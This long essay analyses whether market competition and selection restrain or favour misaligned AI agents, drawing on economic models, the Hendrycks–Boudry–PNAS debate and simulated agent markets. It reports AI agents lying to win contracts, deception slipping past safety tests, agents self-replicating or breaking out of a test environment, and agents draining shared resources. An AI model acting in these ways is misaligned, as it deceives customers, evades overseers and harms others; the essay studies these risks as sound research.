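Antarctic blue whales had no owner and bred slowly. Biologists estimate that there were about 239,000 before industrial whaling. In the 1930–31 season, whalers killed about 29,000, nearly ten times the largest sustainable catch in the example above. By the early 1970s, about 360 were left.

After the Second World War, governments set a yearly limit on the Antarctic whale catch, counted in "blue whale units", with one blue whale equal to two fin whales. But for years they didn't divide the limit among countries, so each fleet raced to catch as much as it could before the season closed.

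Scarcity didn't protect blue whales much either. Fleets kept going south for fin whales, which were still plentiful, and killed the blue whales they met along the way, so finding the last few blue whales cost them little extra.

A sole owner might have preserved more whales, but only if the owner was fairly patient. Blue whales seem to have increased by roughly 7% a year since whaling stopped, although this figure is very uncertain. If r is 7% and the discount rate is 5%, an owner following Clark's rule would have kept a seventh of the original population, or about 34,000 whales, nearly a hundred times as many as the fleets left. An owner with a discount rate of 7% or more would have kept none.

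Overhunting hurt the whaling companies, but not in a way that helped the whales. British and Norwegian companies gave up Antarctic whaling in the 1960s, and some sold their factory ships to Japanese firms. No careful rival could take their place, because none had a separate stock of blue whales.

### What markets select for

Olson's bandit and Clark's company look ahead, but selection could work even on firms that don't. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagines thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be travelling. In the same way, firms that happen to make money survive, whatever their reasons for acting.

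Alchian argues that a firm can survive without maximizing profits: "Realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success". A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, who may all be careless. It may also survive by luck. Suppose two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, with each pair stopping when both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. So a firm's long survival is weak evidence that it has managed its resources well.

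In 1953, Milton Friedman made the bolder claim that selection leaves firms behaving as if they maximised profits. Sidney Winter examined this claim in a dissertation he finished in 1964. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, Winter (2016) recalls that whether it held depended on several assumptions Friedman hadn't mentioned.

Tokumaru's *Innovation and Organization* gives some reasons why markets may fail to remove firms that follow bad rules. Selection requires firms to behave consistently, so it has to act on lasting rules. But profits depend on a firm's actions, and a bad rule can produce the right action under present conditions. The firm then survives until conditions change for long enough to drive it out. Meanwhile, new firms with the same bad rule may enter the industry. Successful firms also alter prices as they expand, which can make their own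 rule less profitable. The possibility that a bad rule produces the right actions for now is especially relevant to a misaligned AI agent, which might earn profits for its owners for years before its goals conflicted with theirs.

Harmful traits can also spread because they come with useful ones, which *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017) compares to hitchhiking in biology. If a firm's AI agents save it $20 million a year and cost it $5 million through misbehaviour, it still beats a rival without them. The market would eventually favour a firm that got the savings without the misbehaviour, but only if somebody could build agents like that.

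Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* shows that a firm with market power can outlast profit-maximising rivals by being spiteful. For example, giving up $1 million in a way that costs each rival $3 million would reduce the firm's own chance of survival, but reduce its rivals' chances more. A firm that ruined a shared resource could gain in the same way if it needed the resource less than its competitors did.

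### Patience and accurate beliefs

Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, work out exactly which traders survive in one kind of market. They assume that markets are complete, which means that people can trade claims on every possible event. Each trader has a discount factor β, the weight given to the next period's consumption relative to this period's. A β of 0.95 corresponds to a discount rate of about 5%. Each trader also has beliefs about how likely the events are. The trader's survival index is

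ln β − D

where D measures how wrong the beliefs are. If event i has a true probability of pᵢ and the trader believes it is qᵢ, then D is the sum over all events of

pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

D is zero when a trader's beliefs are accurate. Over time, the consumption of any trader whose index is below the highest in the market shrinks towards zero.

Suppose two people bet on a fair coin. Ann has a β of 0.97 but thinks heads comes up 55% of the time. Bob knows the coin is fair but has a β of 0.95. Ann's error lowers her index by only 0.005, to about −0.035, while Bob's is −0.051. Ann wins in the long run because her patience more than makes up for her mistake.

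In the simplest version of the model, the growth advantage in the first section's formula equals the difference between their indices, which is about 1.6% per period here. If Ann starts with a thousandth of Bob's wealth, she needs about 440 periods to catch up. If a period is a year, this kind of selection is far too slow to rely on.

The index doesn't include what traders want. Blume and Easley find that how much a trader values different amounts of consumption doesn't affect who vanishes, provided that the value of a little more consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. A patient, well-informed trader who planned to spend the money on something terrible would therefore do as well as one who planned to give it to charity.

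Under Clark's rule, patient owners keep more of a resource, but an owner who can invest elsewhere will compare the resource's growth with the market rate of return. Even a very patient owner gains by selling off whales that grow at 3% and investing the money at 5%. Selection for patience would help protect the whales only after patient investors became rich enough to push the market rate down.

The model also leaves out the destruction of common resources, the kind of damage that matters most here. Its goods arrive from outside in each period, and no trader can reduce the supply. It therefore gives no reason to think that traders who destroy a common resource will lose to traders who protect it.

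### When markets are incomplete

Real markets are incomplete. For instance, nobody can buy useful insurance against the collapse of civilisation, because no insurer would survive to pay the claim. In incomplete markets, mistaken beliefs can be an advantage. In an example from Blume and Easley, an overly optimistic trader saves too much and so comes to dominate the market. *Belief heterogeneity and survival in incomplete markets* (Coury and Sciubba, 2006) found that such markets select for a range of beliefs, including some wrong ones, whatever the traders' discount factors.

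Firms can survive their mistakes too. *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) first models firms that can grow only by reinvesting their own profits. Among firms with the same technology and equally patient owners, the more profitable ones win. But once firms can raise money from investors, selection acts on the investors, and a firm that makes mistakes lasts as long as its investors stay in the market.

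In one of their examples, a misguided investor always puts 87.5% of his savings into a good technology and the rest into one that produces a fifth less than an available alternative. A second investor forecasts the prices that would hold if everyone were rational. Those forecasts are wrong as long as the misguided investor has money, so the second investor makes mistakes too. He ends up with all the wealth only if he starts with more than about 99.94% of it. Otherwise, money can keep flowing to the inferior technology indefinitely. Enthusiastic investors could keep a careless AI developer in business in much the same way.

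### Damage that never reaches the accounts

Even a market with patient, well-informed investors penalizes a firm only for damage that costs the firm itself money. Economists call a cost that falls on someone else an externality. Courts can make the firm pay its victims for some of these costs. But under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they have invested, so the victims usually can't collect more than the company owns.

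Suppose a firm with $10 million in assets can run a risky AI system that earns $2 million in a normal year. Each year there is a 1% chance that the system causes $1 billion of damage and earns nothing. On average, running it costs society a net $8 million or so a year. But the firm can lose only its $10 million, so it expects to gain almost $1.9 million a year.

Bankruptcy removes the firms whose systems fail, but risky firms of this kind may still outgrow careful ones as a group. In a simple example, a thousand of these risky firms reinvest their profits and grow by 20% a year, while a thousand careful firms of the same size grow by 5%. After ten years, about 96 of the risky firms have gone bankrupt, having caused about $96 billion of damage. The survivors have grown about sixfold, so the risky firms together have 5.6 times their original capital, compared with 1.6 times for the careful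 firms. The risky firms therefore hold most of the capital, even though every firm that caused a disaster went bankrupt.

Compulsory insurance, which Hanson suggests might be needed, could change this. An insurer that had to cover the full $1 billion would charge at least $10 million a year, and the risky system would no longer be worth running. But insurance would do little about a disaster large enough to bankrupt the insurers too.

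## Are AI agents under natural selection, or are they bred by people?

An AI model can survive the bankruptcy of the firms that use it, so selection has to act on the agents themselves. Both sides of the main debate accept that this happens in some form, but they disagree about what determines which agents get copied and whether the survivors will be obedient or selfish.

### Why Hendrycks expects selfish AI

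In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks argues that AI development will meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Agents vary because buyers want different things from them and set them different limits. One firm might tell its agent never to break the law, while a less scrupulous firm might tell its agent not to get caught. Traits can pass to later agents even without exact copying, because developers imitate their rivals' successes.

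The conclusion depends on which traits help an agent spread. An agent willing to break the law has options that a stricter agent lacks, even if it seldom breaks it. An agent that only seems useful can win customers too. If a company has built its daily operations around an agent, switching it off would disrupt them, so the agent is more likely to survive whatever its merits. Hendrycks calls agents selfish if they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to.

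Competition also makes it hard to refuse such agents. Hendrycks imagines military leaders who see a 10% chance of losing control of autonomous weapons but are certain to lose a war without them. They might well accept the risk. Companies face a milder version of this choice when their rivals save money by handing more decisions to AI.

Hendrycks partly accepts the argument that competition would limit misaligned AI agents. An AI obsessed with making paperclips would do badly against rivals without that obsession, and an agent that pursues its own power to the extreme can lower its fitness. So competition may remove fanatical agents. But it would replace them with agents that are better at spreading, and Hendrycks compares these to an invasive species.

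The historical evidence that competition makes AI systems selfish is fairly thin. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed rules that engineers could inspect. Later systems taught themselves, and large language models gained abilities their developers had not planned. Competition for performance has evidently left developers with less understanding of what they build, but a system can be hard to understand without being selfish.

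Hendrycks also appeals to the Price equation, a general description of how traits change in a population. The part of it that describes selection is

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is an agent's score on the trait, w is the number of copies it leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if agents with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. Suppose half of all agents are selfish (z = 1) and half are docile (z = 0). If each docile agent leaves three copies and each selfish one leaves one, the selfish share falls from 50% to 25%. If the numbers are the other way round, it rises to 75%. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so they can't tell anyone which of the two to expect.

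### Cowen's request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen asked why Hendrycks had reached such extreme conclusions without a formal model. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, on Marginal Revolution, he suggested two things such a model could include. The first is that people, at least early on, will copy and recommend the AIs that please them. Cowen doubts that most people look for ruthlessness when they hire an assistant, though some buyers may want ruthless AIs.

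The second part of Cowen's argument concerns contracts. Economists have long studied how an employer can get good work from somebody whose effort is hard to observe. Cowen notes that if AIs don't mind risk, the right contract might get the best possible result from them. If they dislike risk, they will shirk somewhat but still do a fair amount of work. If they shirk altogether, people might stop investing in them, which is a form of selection.

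The first ingredient seems stronger. In the textbook contract for a worker who doesn't mind risk, the worker pays the employer a fixed fee and keeps whatever the work earns. That requires a worker who cares about money and has some to lose, which may not be true of an AI agent.

Economists have since built models of this kind, but not all of them support Cowen's optimism. Ely and Szentes, and separately Chassang, found ways selection can work against alignment (see the first section).

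### Domesticated AI

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich agree that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. Dog breeding meets them too, and many breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. His premises establish selection in a broad sense that includes breeding, but his conclusions require blind selection, in which nobody chooses which variants survive.

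Boudry and Friederich judge whether something is domesticated by who controls its reproduction. By that standard, AI systems easily qualify, while house cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. People decided to build GPT-5, which did not arise as the offspring of a GPT-4 that had competed in the wild. Boudry and Friederich also expect developers to try to weed out systems that show signs of deceit or power-seeking.

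They treat the difference between breeding and blind selection as a matter of degree, using a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. He places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space", whose dimensions measure how closely each population resembles a textbook case of natural selection. One dimension is how faithfully traits are copied. Another is how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. A third is whether small changes in design usually cause small changes in fitness, which lets a population improve gradually.

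Wild rabbits would come close to the textbook case of natural selection in most respects. AI systems are further from it, because developers borrow from one another and sometimes replace a whole design at once. Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is that intelligent people direct the process. In their view, choosing which variants survive matters more than designing them, because a breeder can get docile animals even from random variation.

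The framework shows why Lewontin's conditions predict so little. But AI isn't safe just because it differs from the textbook case of natural selection, and borrowing between companies could spread a harmful trait along with a useful one. Boudry and Friederich themselves warn against equating "domesticated" with "safe". An army could breed AI to kill, just as people have bred dogs to fight.

Boudry and Friederich also deny that competition between breeders must reduce safety. Flying became safer while airlines competed for passengers, and the lawsuits that followed the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. But airline passengers have a strong reason to care about safety because they could die in a crash, while a company that buys an AI agent may care much less about harm to outsiders. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI may be harder to regulate than aircraft,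 since it has many more uses and engineers understand it less well.

Boudry and Friederich accept that Hendrycks's fears would be justified if AI systems were to "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money. They also leave aside AI that becomes deceptive in training without any gradual evolution, because that wouldn't be Darwinian, though they admit this would be little comfort to the victims. Their paper therefore rebuts only one explanation of how AI could become dangerous.

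Heylighen defends a similar view by asking where drives come from. Living things have to keep finding food and repairing themselves, and selection has given them an urge to do so. An AI system hasn't needed such an urge, because data centre staff maintain its power supply. If the power failed, it would simply stop. People select AI for usefulness, so it tends to be submissive, and often sycophantic. Heylighen notes that chatbots have encouraged some users in paranoid or suicidal thinking, which shows that an AI bred to please people can still harm them.

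The argument works better for chatbots than for agents. An agent with a week-long task has a reason to keep its server running, even if it has no evolved urge to survive. Heylighen rejects the claim that almost any goal leads to subgoals like this one, arguing that no computer could work through all the consequences of a realistic goal. But an agent doesn't need to work through all of them to recognize that being switched off would prevent it from finishing its task.

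### The 2026 exchange in PNAS

*Evolvable AI*, a warning published in *PNAS* in April 2026 by two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, distinguishes two kinds of scenario. In breeder scenarios, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction. In ecosystem scenarios, selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that selfish copying in an ecosystem reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple programs.

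Müller and colleagues fear that AI agents now bred by people could come to evolve in an ecosystem. Breeding a cow to give more milk doesn't make it better at escaping from the farm, but developers breed AI for cognitive ability, which might help it escape. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that imperfect control selects for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. An agent doesn't have to be clever to be dangerous, since even the rabies virus manipulates mammals. And because AI systems and people share resources, an efficient self-copying system would sooner or later divert some that people need to survive. Müller and colleagues therefore expect selection in an ecosystem to threaten those resources, but selection would have to protect them for the argument that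 it limits AI to hold.

Boudry published a commentary in *PNAS* that July. A longer version, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to escape. Chess programs, for example, far outplay the best grandmasters but are no harder to control than they used to be. That is a fair point about motives, but it shows little about ability, because a chess program cannot write code or argue with its owner.

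The April paper also objected that nobody is in charge of the breeding. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. A developer may select for docility, but platforms may then select for engagement and criminals for skill at attacking computers. Boudry answers that thousands of uncoordinated breeders produced our dogs and crops, and that having many breeders with varied tastes makes it less likely that every AI will end up the same. He grants that harmful AI could still result, as cigarettes did, but says it would come from human intentions and not from blind selection. This is a reasonable use of the terms, but cigarettes are an uncomfortable example because people chose them for decades and a great many died as a result.

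*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) says that people will have to judge complex AI by its outward behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If an agent fails disastrously once in a million tasks, testers who try 10,000 tasks have about a 1% chance of seeing a failure. Customers who then give it 100 million tasks can expect about 100 failures.

Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have nearly always judged animals by their outward traits, without knowing any genetics. That is true, but misjudging an AI model can do more harm than misjudging one dog, because millions of identical copies of the model may be at work the next day.

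The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues fear that deceptive AI could gain leverage over people and use it to acquire the ability to copy itself. Boudry contrasts language models with a moth whose wing pattern fools predators. The moth's genes spread if the trick works, but a deployed model's future copies do not depend on whether it fools anyone. That claim seems too strong, because a developer has a reason to reuse a training recipe if the model wins more customers by hiding its mistakes. Boudry's better reply is that AI companies train against the deception they find, although this does not address the deception they miss.

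By the end, the two sides agreed more about policy than about how large the danger is. Boudry supports banning the release of self-replicating agents and thinks some AI will probably go feral eventually, through accident or malice. But he expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and points out that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts.

This is again the ecological version of the selection argument, and it has limits. Many hosts can die before a parasite becomes milder, as happened with the myxoma virus, and people may not be the hosts that a feral AI agent depends on. Boudry concedes that humans hunted several large animals to extinction, but expects well-behaved AIs to help defend people against feral ones.

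### Who chooses in late 2026?

Most AI agents in use in late 2026 still fit the breeder scenario. Developers decide which models to train and release. Customers and investors pay for the computers, and an agent normally stops running when its owner stops paying. But people control some of these decisions less tightly than others.

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can withdraw it everywhere at once, but nobody can recall copies of the weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Software for running agents also spreads quickly. *Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration* describes OpenClaw, which gives a language model lasting memory, access to tools and a control loop that decides when it acts. OpenClaw launched in late 2025 and had 240,000 stars on the software-sharing site GitHub by early 2026. Stars are more like bookmarks than a count of running agents. People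 still choose to install the software, so they are still breeding agents, but each person does so separately.

AI agents also help make their successors. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code changes the software it will later work on, and that AI-assisted improvements to training alter the systems that produce the next models.

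The Darwin Gödel Machine picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests the result on programming tasks. Müller and colleagues see this as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies that people chose the tests and so remain the breeders. He is right that people set the criteria, but unwanted traits can spread alongside those that raise test scores, as they can alongside those that raise a firm's profits.

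Self-copying is the most direct challenge to human control. Müller and colleagues cite one experiment in which AI systems replicated without being explicitly told to, and another in which they exploited weaknesses in computers to copy themselves without permission. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve, but it could let an ecosystem begin.

Readers of Boudry's post raised another case, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was a serious failure of supervision, but OpenAI still controlled the agents' breeding because it could decide which models to run, retrain or retire.

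People could also lose control over which agents are funded and which are retired. An agent that earned money and rented its own servers would no longer need an owner to pay for it. An owner may also keep paying for an agent they would rather retire if replacing it would stop the business for a month.

Regulators would need some way to tell when breeding has given way to an ecosystem. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call for measurable limits and for assessments of the whole system around a model. One possible measure is m, the average number of further copies that an unsupervised copy makes before someone shuts it down. If m is below 1, an escape dies out after producing an average of

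1 / (1 − m)

copies, including the first. That is 2 copies if m is 0.5 and 10 if m is 0.9. Above 1, the population can keep growing. Even a long series of small outbreaks would be worrying, because the variants that are hardest to shut down leave the most copies, which pushes m up.

### Human choice as the check

As long as people choose which AI agents get copied, they can replace a misaligned agent with a better one before it runs out of resources. A customer can drop it after one bad week, long before it has damaged anything it depends on. People can also select for restraint even when it gives the agent no advantage, which natural selection would not do. If people lose control of copying, there is little reason to expect ecological pressures to restrain the agents, because organisms that share a resource often evolve to overuse it.

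But people select for what they want and can see. They may keep an agent whose harm falls on outsiders, and they may fail to notice that an agent is misaligned. Suppose a deceptive type of agent would win 10% more customers than an honest type in each generation, but people catch and retire a fraction f of the deceptive agents. Relative to the honest type, the deceptive type then multiplies each generation by

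1.1 × (1 − f)

The deceptive type shrinks relative to the honest type only if people catch more than about 9% of deceptive agents. If they catch 20%, it shrinks by 12% a generation. A subtler variant that they catch only 2% of the time would still grow by almost 8% a generation relative to the honest type. For a while, people would find less and less deception while the kind they rarely detect spread.

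## What behaviour does competition among AI agents favour?

People can select only for qualities they check, so how competition affects the others matters a lot. Several research teams have studied this in small simulated markets. The AI agents generally became better at whatever earned them money, votes or copies. Harmful behaviour became rarer where it left the agents worse off, and often became more common where it didn't.

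### A market for arithmetic

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market of 20 AI agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve an arithmetic problem such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

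Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer. In one version of the market, a wrong answer cost 500. In another, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. To replace it, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Sonnet 4.6 rewrite that agent's prompt with some variation.

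An agent could therefore break even by getting 80% of its answers right in the first market, or by using 100 tokens per answer in the second. The original agents got only about 37% right and used about 310 tokens per answer, so a typical agent lost a little over 200 units a round in either market and would have gone bankrupt in about five rounds.

Rewriting prompts might change behaviour even without selection, for example if the model tended to add advice to work carefully. The researchers therefore ran a control with no payments. Each round, they removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. The table gives averages over ten runs of each version.

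| Version | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 | Tokens per answer, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Control | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

With only ten runs, the rise in the control could be due to chance, but it suggests that rewriting alone, if it had any effect, tended to make the agents more accurate. Selection for cheap answers more than offset any such tendency. In the market with fines, final accuracy was significantly higher than in the control, but final token use was not.

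In the market with fines, late prompts included "Double-check your calculations", while in the market that charged per token they included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs with a charge per token, all the final agents descended from a single original agent.

The agents were not told how the market paid them, had no memory and received no feedback, so they could not have been scheming. Some succeeded by chance, like Alchian's travellers who happened to take the road with petrol stations. The experiment is therefore unusually good evidence about selection, as distinct from incentives. Selection worked quickly partly because agents with bad prompts went bankrupt within a few rounds, whereas a real company might keep a mediocre agent for years.

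### Why a quality nobody pays for can collapse

Accuracy fell from 37% to 10% in the market that charged per token, even though that market did not reward or penalise accuracy. This happened because accuracy and token use are correlated traits, which change together under selection because they share a cause. Sonnet 4.6 is better at long multiplication when it writes out the steps, which uses tokens. Across all 1,751 agents in the experiment, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

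The Price equation shows how this works. Suppose the number of copies an agent leaves depends only on a trait x that the market prices, so that w = a + b × x. Selection then changes the average of an unpriced trait y by

b × Cov(x, y) / w̄

Here b is positive if the market rewards x and negative if it charges for x. Suppose half the agents write 400 tokens and get 80% of their answers right, while the other half write 100 tokens and get 10% right. If each short-answer agent leaves three copies and each long-answer agent leaves one, average accuracy falls from 45% to 27.5% in one generation, even if nobody checks the answers.

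An AI agent's restraint could disappear in the same way. If agents that respect limits are slower or turn down profitable jobs, a market that rewards speed and profit will remove restraint even though no customer objects to it. But if cautious agents make fewer expensive mistakes, customers who pay for reliability will also get some caution, even if they didn't ask for it. Knowing which to expect requires measuring how restraint correlates with the traits customers pay for, and that correlation might change with the next model.

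Real customers would presumably stop paying for arithmetic that is wrong 90% of the time, which is a good reason to expect markets to preserve qualities that customers can check and care about. However, Pilgrim and colleagues point out that in some fields people cannot verify an agent's work, or don't bother to.

### Competing for customers and voters

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied something closer to how a company might tune a model for its market. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each topic, a simulated audience of 20 people, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between two versions. El and Zou then trained each model on the version most of the audience preferred. In a variant, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought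 of each version.

Both trained models outperformed their untrained versions in all three settings, although Qwen's gains in sales were small. When real people compared 925 pairs of sales pitches, they preferred the trained Llama's pitch 56.2% of the time.

Harmful content also increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and harm that El and Zou tested, even though they had told the models to stay truthful. The largest relative rise was under the variant method, where the share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The model's win rate against the untrained version was 57.5%. Most of the other increases were smaller. The share of Llama's sales pitches that were misleading, for instance, rose from 2.3% to 2.6%.

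Llama's social media posts were the exception. Disinformation in them fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, yet the trained model still won more often, so an audience doesn't always reward falsehood. Under the simpler method, the misleading share of Qwen's sales pitches rose from 0.9% to 1.4% with almost no gain in sales, so some of the harm may have come from the training process itself rather than from competition. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would help to separate the two causes, as the control did in the arithmetic market.

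In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had two agents compete for a contract. Each had a private description of what it could really do. GPT-4o played both the client, who saw only what the bidders said, and an auditor, who could see the private descriptions and counted false claims. After a bidding session, an agent reflected on how it had gone and rewrote its own instructions once. The researchers tested six models in 50 scenarios.

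When nobody had mentioned deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48% after the rewrite, and the share of its turns containing a deceptive claim rose from 64% to 78%. Both measures increased for all six models. Strategies steered towards deception also transferred well to new contracts. Gemini and Qwen won in all nine new scenarios with such strategies, whereas a Qwen agent steered towards honesty won in about two-thirds.

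Yet competition did not create this dishonesty, since the agents made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions even before the rewrite. When the researchers explicitly allowed deception in single bids, agents made more false claims but won about as rarely as before. Steering towards honesty could also succeed. Gemini won every contract that way, although the auditor still found deception in roughly 40% of turns.

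Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning one that rare alternatives cannot displace once it is common. A single rewrite cannot establish that, because no population of liars had to compete with honest newcomers. The client also could not check claims or remember which contractors had failed to deliver. Reputation might make lying much less profitable in a real market, at least where customers eventually discover the lie.

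### Selection by safety tests

Developers can also select models by how well they score on tests of good behaviour, instead of by how much money they make. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) studies this kind of selection with a simulation that contains no real AI. Each simulated model is a bundle of beliefs. Each belief has a signal, which is how good it looks on the test, and a value, which is how much good or harm it does in the world. Models with better test scores leave more copies. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it looks good on the test but does harm.

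In the simplest version, signals and values follow bell curves centred on zero, with a correlation of ρ between them. The share of beliefs that are deceptive at the start is then

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / (2π)

The share of beliefs that look good on the test but are harmful is 25% if test results are uncorrelated with value (ρ = 0), about 10% if ρ is 0.8, and zero if the test is perfect. When ρ was 0, selection raised this share to about 35%. The test tends to remove beliefs that look bad, so beliefs that look good make up more of what remains, and half of those are harmful.

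In a later version, Eicher drew beliefs from three clusters: benign, neutral and deceptive. Only 10% came from the deceptive cluster, but 32% of beliefs in the final population were deceptive. Some of that rise may come from how Eicher counts deceptive beliefs, since beliefs from the other clusters can also score well and do harm. But the main reason for concern is that the benign and deceptive clusters score equally well on the test, so selecting for high scores mostly removes the neutral beliefs.

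Eicher then tried several remedies. When evaluators became better at recognising value, the deceptive share fell by 4.4 percentage points, but the models' test scores also fell. Changing the questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered the average value. Combining both remedies with mutation, which randomly introduced new beliefs, cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points without lowering scores. Eicher did not test the remedies in pairs, so the results do not show whether all three were necessary. The sizes of these effects depend on invented beliefs and do not show how much deception real tests would miss.

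### When selection favours obeying rules

Competition can also reward good conduct. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models agents that sometimes must choose between finishing a task and obeying a rule. In each generation, all copies of an agent face the same environment, and only those that choose the rewarded action are copied.

Suppose the environment rewards finishing the task in 80% of generations and obeying the rule in the other 20%. An agent maximises its own chance of success by always finishing the task. But if every copy does that, the whole lineage dies the first time the environment rewards obedience, so its chance of lasting 20 generations is about 1%.

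A lineage does better if its copies divide themselves between the two actions. If a share p of them finish the task, and each successful copy leaves m copies, the lineage's long-run growth rate is

0.8 × ln p + 0.2 × ln(1 − p) + ln m

A lineage's growth rate is highest when p is 80%, the same as the share of generations that reward the task. With p at 95%, the growth rate is lower by 0.14 per generation. A lineage at 80% that starts with a thousandth as many copies as one at 95% catches up in about 50 generations. The difference in growth rates is D, the measure of error that Blume and Easley use for traders with mistaken beliefs.

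Something similar could happen if a developer withdrew a misbehaving model everywhere at once. Even a rare penalty could then eliminate a lineage that had long prospered, which gives some support to the idea that selection restrains AI agents. But the best lineage in this example still breaks the rule 80% of the time. Selection favours complete obedience only if the environment never rewards breaking the rule. The exact match also depends on the harsh assumption that an agent leaves no copies when it chooses wrongly.

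Brennan and colleagues also compare ways an agent might choose between doing its task and following the rule. The agent can give each a fixed weight. If the task has any positive weight, a valuable enough task will outweigh the rule, even if people never reward breaking it. An agent can instead learn from how often the environment has rewarded each choice, which they call socialization when people provide the rewards.

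Later training can undo socialization. For example, an agent might break a rule 10% of the time after seeing people reward obedience in 900 of 1,000 cases. If it counts every case equally, it will break the rule about 18% of the time after 100 rounds of training that reward only the task, and 50% of the time after 800 rounds. With twice as much experience with people, the same change would take twice as many rounds, but an agent with a limited memory is more vulnerable. A built-in prohibition avoids this problem but also prevents the agent from learning that a rule was mistaken.

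Brennan and colleagues state that their model makes agents well behaved only if the environment rewards good behaviour. A badly designed environment would socialize agents into bad behaviour just as effectively.

### Sharing a fishery

Restraint towards a shared resource is central to the selection argument. Researchers have tested AI agents on it since 2024, when Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a lake of fish, a pasture or a river. Under the rules described in *Theory of Scene* (2026), the resource holds up to 100 units, and the agents privately decide how much to take each round. What remains then doubles, up to 100 units. The resource collapses if it falls below 5 units, and a game lasts at most 12 rounds. Agents that start with a full lake can therefore take a total of 50 fish every round without reducing the stock.

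*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that all but a small fraction of the models in the original study did not keep the resource going, mostly because they failed to reason about the long-term effects of their harvests.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tried a version of the fishery with eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each community had five agents, and each agent needed seven fish a round to survive. The lake could supply 50 fish a round, and the community needed 35. Even so, only 52.5% of communities lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving. The share rose to 75% when the agents could write laws and vote on them, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons.

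Laws helped less when fish were scarce. In one version, the lake shrank until the agents needed their early savings to get through, and 5% of communities survived intact, with or without laws. In another, the lake shrank so far that fishing alone could not feed all five agents, and almost every community failed. Those failures are weak evidence about restraint, because some agents had to leave or starve unless the group had other resources. Agents often proposed expelling somebody, but across all three versions voters passed only 1.6% of the expulsion proposals that came with a preview naming who would go. Communities this reluctant to remove members may also struggle to police those who overuse a resource.

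*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents would limit their use of a shared resource when it was feasible to do so. Four copies of one model each managed a household, and the households shared a reserve of electricity for 24 rounds. The reserve renewed itself fastest when it was half full. The agents could not communicate. Each had instructions to keep its own household's power on, and had information that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity.

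All three models (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3) conserved the reserve when it could renew itself as fast as they needed. In the scarcest condition, the agents needed 11 kilowatt-hours a round from the reserve, and it could replace at most 9.17. They could have closed the gap, about 5% of their total night-time demand, by switching off less important equipment, but they nearly emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs and had to buy far more electricity from the grid in the second half. Letting the models reason for longer helped Gemini a lot but did not significantly help the other two.

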